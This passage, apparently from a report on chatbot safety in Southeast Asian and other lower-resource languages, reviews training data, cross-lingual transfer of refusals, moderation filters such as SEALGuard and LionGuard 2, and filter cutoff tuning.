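The quality of training examples can matter more than their number. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a Hindi experiment in which 40,000 carefully filtered translations worked at least as well as 200,000 unfiltered ones. Another team reported a 99% reduction in toxic output in Singlish, the English-based everyday speech of Singapore, but toxic language is much easier to recognise than bad medical advice.

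### Transferring safety from English

Some developers try to carry safety over from English instead of collecting new examples. One method trains the model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones as clearly in other languages as in a well-covered one. Other methods edit or replace the parts of the network that seem to control refusal. Lemofouet and colleagues report that several of these methods reduced harmful answers with little loss of general ability, though the methods have hardly been tried on African languages.

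Transfer can also make models less safe. In one study, training open models to imitate the refusals of OpenAI's o1-mini raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 16.6 percentage points. Some of the imitated answers were ambiguous half-refusals, which seem to have contributed to the increase. Removing them made the increase smaller.

Teaching a model a new language can also weaken its safety training, even if all the new text is harmless. This might explain why SEA-LION's safety score fell so sharply after Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues trained it further on Thai text. It might also partly explain why Sailor2 and SahabatAI did badly in *IndoSafety*, although their developers may have done less safety training.

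### Separate filters

A filter is easier to add because the developer doesn't have to retrain the chatbot. SEALGuard, a filter trained on prompts in Southeast Asian languages, improved the rate of blocking harmful prompts by 48% over LlamaGuard, according to Lemofouet and colleagues. They also report that translating a text into English before checking it for toxicity works better than a multilingual filter for most lower-resource languages. But translation adds a step to every message and may soften or lose the harmful part.

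Filters made for one Southeast Asian country don't always work well elsewhere in the region. LionGuard 2, made for Singapore, beat commercial moderation services across 17 benchmarks in its developers' tests. But on the general prompts used by Tasawong and colleagues, it scored 72.7 in the Southeast Asian languages, below OpenAI's service at 78.3. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes newer filters designed for the region's cultures as well as its languages.

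Developers can also adjust existing filters with little effort. Most filters flag a text when they estimate at least a 50% chance that it is harmful. Tasawong and colleagues found that two filters, LlamaGuard-3 and ShieldGemma 9B, best balanced catching harmful text against flagging harmless text with a cutoff of around 10%. A lower cutoff catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless messages. Telling a model to consider local norms raised Gemma-SEA-LION's score on culturally difficult prompts by 7.3 points in the regional languages, but lowered the scores of Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o. The instruction seems to help only if the model has already learned about the culture.

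For remedies, developers would need a different kind of training example, made up of ordinary patients' questions in Indonesian and answers that explain what the evidence shows and warn against stopping a prescribed drug. Some should be about harmless uses of jamu, so that the model doesn't learn to warn against every herb. Writing the questions need not be a huge project. Zaghouani and colleagues produced 2,951 short safety prompts in Albanian, including 354 on dangerous or unfounded health advice. The answers would take longer, because pharmacists would have to check them.
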